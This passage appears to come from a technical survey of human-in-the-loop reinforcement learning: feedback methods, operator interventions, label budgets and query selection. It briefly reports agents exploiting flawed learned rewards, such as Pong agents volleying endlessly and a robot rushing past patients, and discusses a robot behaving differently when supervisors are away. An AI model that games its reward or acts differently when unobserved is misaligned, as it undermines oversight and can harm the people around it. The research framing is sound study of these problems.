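Suppose the hospital robot has a third route, through the lobby, that takes 10 minutes. While the robot always uses the lobby, the 6-minute corridor has an advantage of 4. That advantage falls to zero once the robot always takes the corridor, and to −1.6 once it switches to the courtyard. So a porter who praises the corridor at first, then says nothing about it, and later objects to it is being consistent.

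To test whether people behave this way, MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told the workers that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved as described in its first two runs, but in the third every dog took the "alright" route, which was safe but too long. Workers rated the first step of that run on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

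So people gave the same step praise or punishment depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. The exact formula fits the results less well. It predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that repeated itself and the harshest feedback for one that got worse. Instead, the repeating dog received the lowest average feedback, though the difference between those two dogs was not statistically significant.

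Their method, COACH, changes the policy directly. Positive feedback makes the agent's recent actions more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The agent explores through the randomness in its policy, which shrinks as the agent settles on particular actions.

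One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, even though the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For one behaviour, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, led it to a cylinder with the ball, and then gave a strong reward that reinforced a long series of past actions. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

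TAMER learnt only the three simplest behaviours and tended to forget what it had learnt. Once, after many quick rewards for staying still, it predicted strong approval for doing so. A single weaker reward then lowered that prediction, and the agent drove off. COACH cannot make this mistake, because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. However, the trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well other people would do with either method.

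### What silence means

Each method also needs a rule for silence. COACH leaves the policy unchanged, which is right if the trainer has stopped commenting because the robot now does as they wish. TAMER also makes no change, because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may be distracted or may have left. Advise counts only the labels it receives. Reward shaping treats silence as a reward of zero, which can be a problem after a period of praise. If the robot expects +1 for every corridor trip, it will lower its estimate of the corridor when the porter stops praising it, and may abandon a route the porter still likes.

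Silence can also carry information. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, a method that estimates how often a trainer comments on good and on bad actions. Suppose the porter says "right" after 30% of good actions and "wrong" after 90% of bad ones. Silence then follows 70% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, so if good and bad actions are equally common, an action that gets no comment has a 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 88% chance of being good. But if the porter has left, the robot will conclude that everything it does is probably good.

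### Feedback that only directs exploration

When feedback determines the agent's goal, errors in the feedback distort the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called HuGE, in which people influence only where the agent explores. People see two situations the agent has already reached and say which is closer to the goal. A model fitted to these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula estimates how far each visited situation is from the goal. The agent picks a situation that seems close, returns to it and acts randomly from there.

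The policy itself learns from the resulting runs, without any human labels. A run that was supposed to reach the ward but ended in the laundry is still a correct example of how to reach the laundry. From many such examples, the policy learns to reach any place the agent has visited, and eventually the goal.

HuGE picks a situation at estimated distance d with a probability proportional to exp(−αd), where α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice. With α = 1 and three situations at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If people wrongly rank the most useful situation last, the agent will still start from it 9% of the time, so the mistake slows exploration but does not stop it.

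Torne and colleagues found results consistent with this in a simulated building with four rooms. When they added more random error to simulated labels, the agent needed more time steps but eventually learnt the task just as well. It also succeeded when the labels stopped before it had found the last room, though much more slowly. However, the errors in these tests were random and the environment was small. If raters all made the same mistake in a building with thousands of places to start from, the agent could almost never start from a useful one.

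In the four-room experiments, asking for labels after every run took fewer time steps but more labels than asking every 15, 100 or 500 runs. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 20 or 100, but asking for one at a time was much worse. In simulation, where trials are easy to run, it makes sense to ask less often. With a real robot, trials are usually the bottleneck, so more labels may be worth collecting.

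For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels whenever it suited them, and the agent learnt better from these than from simulated labels. A real robot learnt to pick up and place objects with about 130 human labels over 20 hours. It started from five demonstrations, because learning from scratch would have taken too long. HuGE also only works for tasks that consist of reaching a recognisable situation. It could teach a robot to reach the ward, but not to avoid startling anyone on the way, because that depends on how the robot gets there.

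### Taking over the controls

On a physical robot, random exploration is slow and can break things. In human-in-the-loop robot learning, an operator watches the robot practise and takes control when it gets into trouble. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the system that most later work starts from. Before training, an operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A program learns from these examples to recognise success in camera images. The operator also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse.

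HIL-SERL keeps one collection of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience. It adds the operator's actions to both, but the robot's actions only to the second. Each training step draws equally from the two collections, so the robot keeps learning from a few human examples even after it has gathered far more experience. It uses the human actions as evidence about what leads to success, rather than as behavior to copy, and can replace them with better ones.

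Robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in every test on tasks that included inserting memory cards, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt. Robots that only imitated people, mostly with a similar number of demonstrations and corrections, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for the HIL-SERL robots. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of HIL-SERL training, though the timing belt took 6. The operator intervened often at first but had stopped by the end of training on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted the intervention rate.

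The corrections mattered on hard tasks. With 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every time on all three tasks tested. It flipped an object in a pan successfully every time with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, but Luo and colleagues considered corrections impractical for that task.

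*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three situations in which HIL-SERL needs its operator. The robot may hover around one spot, it may keep moving away from the object because its value estimates are wrong, or it may be exploring normally but about to hit something. In the first two, the operator makes up for poor exploration or faulty learning, while the third is mainly a matter of safety.

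#### When a rescue rewards the mistake

When a human operator rescues a robot from a mistake, the learner can overvalue the mistake. Suppose the robot turns the wrong way, the operator takes over, and the task succeeds ten steps later. A learner that discounts the final reward of 1 by γ = 0.95 per step will value the wrong turn at 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, although the robot would have failed on its own. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeated long interventions that end in success, particularly early in training. Two 2026 papers, *ReF-HIL* and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the same problem and propose ways to correct the value estimates.

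Another remedy is to treat the takeover itself as feedback. RLIF, an earlier method, gives the robot a negative reward when the operator steps in. The robot can then learn from an operator who recognises trouble but steers badly. The robot receives no penalty if the operator does nothing, so this method also treats inaction as acceptance.

This requires operators to step in at the right moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures five times each and asked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. If a robot acts ten times a second, a difference of a third of a second shifts the penalty by three actions.

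Zhang and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action and picks the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. This caution is the opposite of the optimistic bonus that encourages agents to try uncertain actions. On a simulated box-arranging task, removing the cautious rule lowered the success rate by 13.4% and led to more safety violations. With the rule, the robot reached 94% success, well above RLIF and HIL-SERL. In these simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. On two real robots, with people supplying the corrections, the method passed 90% success within an hour.

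*Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of interventions as part of the reward, but restricts exploration further by learning only adjustments to a fixed policy, which was learnt from demonstrations. This should be safer than changing the whole policy, but it depends on good enough demonstrations. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, an older method of this kind, without interventions, failed completely on the memory card and dashboard tasks, the same tasks on which imitation had done badly.

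#### Replacing the operator

Continuous supervision takes a lot of human time, and in 2026 several groups automated most of it. *UniIntervene* (2026) intervenes when the robot's estimated chance of success keeps falling. Across five real tasks, it raised average success from HIL-SERL's 81% to 88% and cut the human intervention rate from 34.3% to 14.6%.

Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training when to help. It chooses between letting the robot's policy act, steering the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and running a programmed plan for the task. Both kinds of help carry a small penalty. Such a system can itself explore too little. If help works well early on, the system may keep choosing it and never detect that the robot has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make the robot work unassisted at regular intervals, for longer periods as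 it gets better.

| Method | Average success on five tasks | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.7% | 0.8% |

HIL-SERL did worse here than in Luo and colleagues' own tests, but the tasks were different. In the towel-folding task, people controlled the robot 77% of the time under HIL-SERL and not at all under *UniIntervene++*. The intervention rate doesn't include the work of giving demonstrations and writing the planning program, so the total saving in human effort is smaller than it appears in the table.

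### Which agents can outgrow their trainers

An agent that learns from a trainer's evaluations can outperform the trainer, but improving beyond what the trainer can recognise is harder. That requires another signal that can show when the trainer is wrong.

| Method | What the human signal does | What can correct a mistaken trainer |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Replaces the reward | Only later feedback |
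| Reward shaping | Adds to the reward | The environment's reward, if the feedback is weak or fades |
| Action biasing, control sharing | Influences the choice of action | The environment's reward, as the influence fades |
| Advise | Provides evidence about the best action | The environment's reward, unless the trainer often repeats the mistake |
| COACH | Adjusts the current policy | Only later feedback |
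| HuGE | Directs exploration | The agent's record of which places it reached |
| HIL-SERL | Takes control and provides examples | An automatic check for success |

The clearest evidence that agents can outperform their human teachers comes from robots that learn from both corrections and an automatic success signal. The robots trained by Zhang and colleagues completed both real tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated them. This is possible because later rewards count for less, so a robot earns more by succeeding sooner, regardless of the operator's speed.

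However, the automatic signal also comes from people. HIL-SERL's success detector learns from examples that an operator collected, and it is generally right more than 95% of the time. A robot that practises for hours may find cases where the detector is wrong, so Luo and colleagues add examples to correct these errors. The detector also measures only success. If the hospital robot's check records only whether the medicine arrived and how long it took, the robot may find a faster route than the porter knows, but it may also learn to rush past patients. A design that lets the porter's influence fade would then remove the only signal that discourages rushing.

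## Deciding when to ask and how many labels to buy

A porter's time costs money, so asking for a label is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does and the agent will act for long enough afterwards to recover the cost.

### What one label is worth

Suppose an agent knows an action that pays 0.5 per step. It also has an untried action that pays either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and only a person can tell which. The untried action is worth 0.5 on average, so without a label the agent gains nothing by switching. With a perfect label, it switches if the answer is 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. Half the time it therefore gains 0.4 on every remaining step. With ten steps left, the label is worth

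0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.0

If the label is right only 70% of the time, the untried action yields an average reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 after a "good" label. Switching then gains the agent 0.16 per step, and the label is "good" half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.16 × 10 = 0.8. In general, a label that is right with probability p is worth 0.2 × (2p − 1) × the number of steps left.

| Steps left | Perfect label | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
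|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 8 |

At a price of 1, a perfect label is worth buying if more than 5 steps remain, and a label that is 70% accurate needs at least 13. At a price of 10, the thresholds are 50 and 125 steps. If the untried action could yield a reward of at most 0.5, labels would have no value, because no answer would make the agent switch to it.

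Labels add value unevenly. Suppose the agent already has one "good" label that is 70% likely to be right. If a second such label is also "good", the agent carries on as before. If it is "bad", the two cancel out and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. The second label on its own is therefore worth nothing, and an agent that considers one label at a time would stop after the first. But a majority of three such labels is right 78% of the time, which raises the total value over 100 steps from 8 to 11.4. At a price of 1 per label, the second and third are worth buying together, and the agent needs the third only if the first two disagree.

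### When seeing the reward has a price

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to request a label showing the reward. It earns the reward either way, and it aims to maximise total reward minus the total penalty for labels.

The usual exploration rules don't work for deciding when to buy a label. Optimism and Thompson sampling choose actions by how good they might be, and buying a label never makes an action better, so an agent that follows them would always prefer taking an action without a label to taking the same action with one. A greedy rule that buys a label only if that label alone is likely to be worth buying also fails, because one more label seldom changes which action looks best.

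Paying for labels also makes learning more expensive in the long run. To tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by a small gap Δ, an agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each observation of the worse action costs only Δ, so finding the better action costs about 1/Δ in total. If each observation has a fixed price c, the total is about c/Δ². The agent can also give up and pick either action, which costs up to Δ on each of n steps. The worst gap is the one at which learning and giving up cost the same:

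- With free rewards, 1/Δ = nΔ, so the loss is about √n.
- With paid rewards, c/Δ² = nΔ, so the loss is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

Over a million steps with c = 1, the regret is about 1,000 with free rewards and 10,000 with paid ones, ignoring constant factors.

When the agent chooses among the same few actions at every step, the best plan is to buy labels at the start and then stop for good. If it waits to buy a label, it learns nothing in the meantime and has less time left to use the answer. The difficulty is deciding when to stop. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many labels in a row it would take to change the agent's estimate of the best action. The agent keeps buying only while the total price of those labels is below a constant times the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was less sensitive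 to changes in the price.

Agents that pass through a sequence of states also have to decide where to ask. Every trip by the hospital robot starts at the pharmacy door, so a label for leaving through the door cannot affect its choice of route. Krueger and colleagues give the opening position in chess as another example of a state that no policy can avoid. They suggest setting the number of labels for an action in a given state in proportion to

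trips left × value per trip of knowing the reward / price of a label

Suppose knowing the reward for the loading dock would improve each of a robot's remaining 400 trips by 0.05 on average. The total gain would be 20, so if a label costs 2, the robot should buy about 10 labels there. In a test environment where the path forked only at the end, agents using rules of this kind did better than agents that asked about every state equally often. In a simple chain of states, the same rules led agents to buy too many labels and do worse. When labels were expensive, buying no labels worked remarkably well in the chain.

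Where an agent should ask for labels depends on where the path forks. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an environment in which the path forks at the start. There the agent should ask everywhere, since every later reward affects the first choice. An agent can find the forks without labels by first learning the layout of the building.

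### When nobody is there to answer

The agent can't always get a label, because the porter may be at lunch. A monitored decision process models this with a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor can be a person who comes and goes, a sensor with limited range or a button that the agent has to press. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent sees it, so a trip that frightens a patient is just as bad when the porter is away.

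*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a simple example of why optimism can fail here. An agent starts in a corridor with a small coin close by on its left and a large coin far away on its right. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, it never corrects its estimate, and it takes the small coin every time.

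Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to separate exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including actions such as pressing the button. If the lowest count is below a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries that action, however poor it looks. Otherwise it does what looks best. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the agent explores less and less over time. They prove that this leads to the best policy, provided the agent can see every reward under some condition. In small simulated worlds, it was the only method of six that usually found the best policy under every type of monitor. Hiding rewards at random half the time was enough to mislead the optimistic agent.

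Some rewards may stay hidden for good. If no porter ever enters the loading dock, an agent that keeps going there to learn what the dock is worth will waste its time. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. This pessimism alone would keep the agent away from places where it could see the reward with some effort, so the agent sets aside some runs for finding hidden rewards. The method outperformed that of Parisi and colleagues in 43 of 48 small test problems and roughly matched it in the other five.

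Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how long learning takes. It grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the agent's lowest chance of seeing a reward, leaving out rewards it can never see. If the porter looks up only one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if the porter always watches. In one test, agents that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps, so it may help to give a robot the porter's timetable. The drawback of pessimism is that the robot will avoid the loading dock even if it is the fastest route.

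### Exploring first and asking later

If trials are easy to run but labels are hard to get, the agent can do all its exploring before anyone judges it. Kong and Yang (2023) analyse a two-phase method of this kind in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. In the first phase, the agent receives no task reward, only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the second, a program picks a small, informative set of the recorded actions, and a person marks each one good or bad. The agent then plans a policy from its recorded experience and a reward function learnt from these labels.

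The number of labels this requires is at most proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

H × D² / Δ²

Here H is the number of steps in a run and D measures how complicated the reward can be. Δ is the margin by which the labels' accuracy exceeds 50%, so it is 0.3 when people are right at least 80% of the time on every action. At 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the limit is nine times higher.

The limit does not depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to perfect the policy has to be. In this setting every action is either good or bad. Once the labels have established which actions are good, the learnt reward is exactly right, and the agent can improve its policy by exploring more, without more labels. In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when the program did not select labels by how informative they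 were.

The guarantee depends on the margin holding everywhere, so it fails for any action that most raters misjudge. The first phase also requires the agent to go almost anywhere, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. But the organisers can send out the questions in a single batch, so nobody has to stand by while the agent learns. They can also reuse the recorded exploration for several tasks, each with its own labels.

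*PEBBLE* (2021) applies a similar idea to simulated robots with neural networks. Before anyone gives feedback, the agent practises reaching as many different situations as it can, so the clips people compare show more varied behaviour than those of an untrained robot, which would mostly twitch on the floor. After that, the agent alternates between collecting labels and practising.

*PEBBLE* also gets more use out of each label by relabelling old experience. The agent stores its past steps with the rewards the reward model predicted for them. Each time new labels change the reward model, the method recalculates all the stored rewards. If the hospital robot has recorded 5,000 trips and a porter's new comparisons show that startling patients is bad, the robot can learn this from all 5,000 trips without repeating any.

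*PEBBLE* used 400 to 1,400 labels per task from simulated raters. It also used 50 to 200 human labels to teach new behaviours, but these came from the researchers themselves, who knew the method and what they wanted to see. Kong and Yang point out that agents of this kind take about a million steps, so people judge only a tiny part of what the agent does.

Sometimes the agent can learn only from recorded experience, and the budget covers labels for only part of it. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied which states to label in that case, with a learner that treats every missing reward as zero. The most useful labels were for states along the best path and states that helped the agent return to it after a mistake. Labelling only successful corridor trips would therefore leave the robot unable to recover from a wrong turn.

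Testing every possible set of states to find the best one to label is impractical even in small problems, since there are over 10 billion ways to choose 10 states out of 50. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the policy most, takes only 455 tests and often came close to the best set. But each test requires measuring how good the resulting policy is, and a developer who could do that easily might not need labels. Simpler rules, such as labelling the states that occur most often, worked well in some environments and badly in others. Picking states at random worked surprisingly well where rarely visited states mattered.

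### Asking when progress stops

Other methods spread their questions throughout training. Early labels can improve more of the training, but an agent that knows little about its environment may ask about things that turn out not to matter. One compromise is to ask only when the agent seems stuck.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) introduce SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Under SPARQ, the agent asks for help if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It waits for a while after each question and stops asking when the budget runs out. They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program standing in for the person.

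| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ matched constant questioning with about half the feedback, but so did asking at random. The experiment therefore shows that the robot needed fewer answers, but gives no evidence that SPARQ chose better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that random questions did well because the task was simple and help was about equally useful at any time. They expect timing to matter more on harder tasks, which they did not test. Any new timing rule needs to be compared with random questions at the same rate, because comparing it with constant questioning mostly measures how much of the feedback was unnecessary.

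Studies disagree about how often to give feedback. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, cite some that found more feedback better, others that favoured a moderate amount, and one in which very frequent feedback delayed the start of learning. To find out why, they trained simulated robot arms with two, four or seven moving joints to reach a target. After each movement, a program checked with a fixed probability whether the hand had moved away from the target. If it had, the robot undid the movement and tried another. They tested eleven probabilities from 0 to 0.99, with 20 agents for each.

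The conflicting findings reappeared at different levels of difficulty. The best rate also changed during training, so Harnack and colleagues conclude that no single rate is ideal and that the rate should change as the agent becomes more skilled. Their teacher was simulated, so asking it took no human time. With real people, the best rate also depends on what else is scarce. In the tests of HuGE, for example, asking after every run saved time steps but took more labels.

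### Exploring while someone is watching

When a supervisor comes and goes, the agent can save its experiments for when someone is there to judge them. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a household robot that puts away cups. If the robot looks for better methods while nobody is home, the owner may return to a floor covered in broken glass.

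Their method builds on Advise, which treats each label as evidence about the best action. While a person is watching, the robot picks actions the person has not yet seen in that situation half the time and actions the person has approved the other half. While nobody is watching, it takes only approved actions. If it has none, it falls back on Advise. The hospital robot would try the loading dock when the porter is there and keep to the corridor at night.

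In a simulation, the robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off, and a program gave the feedback. The gain over Advise was largest when supervision was scarce:

| Supervised share of the 100 runs | Gain in total reward over Advise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 6% |

The researchers also tested the method on a real robot and got usable data from ten people. It did slightly better than Advise while people were in the laboratory, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference was larger when the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation, though still not statistically significant. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues told the robot when someone was paying attention. A robot that had to judge this itself might mistake a porter looking at a phone for a supervisor, and experiment when nobody was ready to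 stop it.

### Choosing a cheaper kind of help

An agent can also save human effort by asking for less demanding feedback. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a program to choose what kind of help a translation system should request for each sentence. The system could ask a person to correct the whole translation, counted as one unit of effort per character changed, or to click on the words that were right, counted as one unit per word. It could also train on its own translation, which took no human effort, or skip the sentence. The program's reward was the improvement in translation quality divided by one plus the units of effort.

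Asking for full corrections every time improved translations by 0.6 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, and required changes to 417,000 characters. Mixing the types of feedback gave 0.4 to 0.5 points for as little as a twenty-third of the effort. A developer who needs the last tenth of a point still needs full corrections, because the program favoured immediate gains over long-term ones.

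The program's choices depended little on the individual sentences. It behaved much like an ε-greedy rule that uses the feedback type with the best record three-quarters of the time and one of the others in the remaining quarter. Kreutzer and Riezler conclude that the mixture of feedback types mattered more than which sentence got which type. However, they derived both the feedback and its cost from existing human translations, so the clicks were never wrong and no translator had to switch between tasks. They also counted training on the system's own output as free, which favours that option.

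### Many cheap labels or fewer expert ones

The price of a label depends mostly on how long it takes and who gives it. The crowdworkers who judged robot clips for Yu and colleagues took about 9 seconds per clip, which comes to 3 cents per label at $12 an hour, before platform fees. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes longer. A five-minute comparison costs $1 at the same wage, and a ten-minute comparison by an expert who earns $60 an hour costs $10. At those rates, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost $33,000 with crowdworkers and $330,000 with experts. Outside RLHF, a single label can cost thousands of dollars. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of testing one candidate drug in a laboratory, which also takes weeks.

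Suppose a developer has $11,000 to spend at these example prices, crowdworkers are right 72% of the time, and experts are right 90%. The value of the crowd's labels depends on whether crowdworkers make mistakes independently. The last column uses the earlier example, in which crowdworkers are also right 72% of the time overall, but a confident tone misleads most of them on one pair in five.

| Purchase | Pairs judged | Right if crowd mistakes are independent | Right if one pair in five is misleading |
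|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label per pair | 11,000 | 72% | 72% |
| Majority of 11 crowd labels per pair | 1,000 | 94% | 84% |
| One expert label per pair | 1,100 | 90% | 90% |

If mistakes are independent, crowd labels are the better purchase, because eleven cost about the same as one expert label and their majority vote is right more often. Spreading the crowd labels over 11,000 different pairs is even better for training a reward model, because the model averages out mistakes across similar pairs. A label that is right 72% of the time carries 0.145 bits of information, and one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53, so the 11,000 crowd labels carry up to 1,590 bits, compared with 584 for the 1,100 expert labels. By this measure, experts are worth hiring only if they charge less than 3.7 times as much per label as crowd workers.

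If crowd workers make the same mistakes, neither collecting more votes per pair nor spreading the labels over more pairs will remove them. An expert who checks the facts is then worth the higher price, as long as experts do not share the crowd's preference for confident answers.

Before committing the whole budget, a developer can test for shared mistakes by having experts judge some pairs that the crowd has decided by majority vote. In this example, experts would agree with the crowd on 85% of pairs if the crowd's mistakes were independent, and on 77% if one pair in five were misleading. With 100 pairs, which would cost $1,000, that difference is barely detectable. Reading the pairs on which they disagree may reveal more than the percentage does, because confident but false answers would appear repeatedly among them.

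Which label to buy also depends on how often the agent will use the answer. Suppose the rewards in the first example are in cents, so the untried action pays 0.9 or 0.1 cents each time. A single 72% label for $1 pays for itself after about 1,140 uses, and a single 90% expert label for $10 after 6,250. Beyond 12,500 uses, the expert label is more profitable. A robot that learns one ward's routes may never make that many trips, but a popular chatbot could answer the same kind of question that often in a day. Developers of widely used models can therefore justify paying more for a label than the developer of a single robot could, although cheaper labels from AI judges change the comparison.

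## Choosing which behaviours people compare

If a robot has recorded 1,000 trips, there are 499,500 possible pairs to compare. A developer who can pay for 500 labels has to pick about one pair in a thousand. The best pairs are those whose answer is uncertain and could change what the agent does, but the common selection rules are mostly based on only one of these qualities.

### Random pairs and disagreement

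The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random. This takes almost no computation, and the labels reflect what the agent has done. But many of the labels provide little information. If the reward model correctly gives a 99% chance that the porter will prefer one of two trips, the porter's answer provides only 0.08 bits on average.

Asking about pairs with a predicted chance of 50% may be better, depending on the cause of the prediction. The reward model may have had too few labels to separate the trips, or many labels showing that the trips are equally good. In the second case the porter is equally likely to choose either trip, so paying for the answer is a waste.

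An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same task, can tell these cases apart. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained three reward models, each on a random resample that left out about 37% of the labels. The predictions of such models tend to differ more where labels are scarce. The researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict the winner, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If all three models give the first trip a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.11, so the rater sees that pair first.

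Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with random selection. They used 700 labels per task for simulated robots and 5,500 per Atari game, all from simulated raters. They report that choosing pairs by disagreement made the agent worse in some tasks. They averaged only five runs per robot task and three per game, so small differences could be noise, but the rule did not reliably improve results. They call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by how useful they expected the answer to be.

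Using disagreement to choose comparisons can fail in at least two ways. Models trained on the same labels have the same gaps in their training data. If no porter has compared trips that pass a patient, all three models may predict with high confidence that the faster trip is better, and the rule will never select those trips for comparison. Models also tend to disagree about strange behaviour, which people may find hard to judge or the agent may never repeat.

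The timing of the labels mattered more. In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early labels did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learnt to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley endlessly. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore collected labels throughout training, but requested about half as many per step each time the total number of steps doubled.

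### Informative questions the agent has no use for

Suppose the hospital robot now chooses only between the corridor and the courtyard, but its records include a trip from the first week when it circled the laundry. The reward models have few labels for the laundry and their predictions for it differ, so the porter gets a question about that trip. The answer improves the reward models but doesn't change which routes the robot takes.

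Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods that store and reuse old experience often ask people to compare behaviour unlike that of the current policy. In a simple test, an agent had to cross a square field to a goal using only eight comparisons. Most of the clips showed places that the current policy seldom visited, whether the program chose them at random or by disagreement. The agent learnt much faster when the program chose only from recent behaviour.

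Their remedy is to pick pairs at random from the latest runs, usually the last ten. A short calculation explains why this can work. Suppose the reward model's average error is ε in the situations the current policy visits, and the agent's own calculation of long-term value adds an error of α. The error in the agent's estimate of how well it is doing is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the weight on later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 1. Errors in places the policy never visits do not enter the formula at all. But the formula concerns only how well the agent can judge its present behaviour, and it offers no help in finding better behaviour that the agent has never tried.

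Hu and colleagues compared their full method with *PEBBLE*, which chose pairs by disagreement. Simulated raters supplied the labels. The first four rows show total reward and the last shows the success rate.

| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | Recent pairs | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
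| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Results varied widely between the five runs of each task, and the gain on the door task is too small to mean much. The full method also trained more often on recent experience and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the gains in the table. Still, when the researchers added only the new selection rule to *PEBBLE*, results clearly improved on all three tasks they tested. The full method also beat *PEBBLE* on the cheetah task with 100 human labels, though the researchers gave those labels themselves.

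Mixing in older behaviour, by drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history, lowered performance. Exploration still mattered, because agents did worse without the part of the learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. Hu and colleagues therefore treat exploring in behaviour and exploring in questions as separate choices. In their view, the agent should try new things, and people should judge what it is doing now. Questions can also come from too few recent runs, in which case the pairs look alike and the agent learns little from them.

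This mismatch cannot arise when people compare only fresh behaviour from the current policy, as in most online RLHF for language models. However, the current policy may never produce the behaviour worth asking them about.

### Why varied answers may not be enough

Most online RLHF explores passively. The policy samples two answers to a prompt, and raters see only the variety that random sampling produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even when there are only two possible answers.

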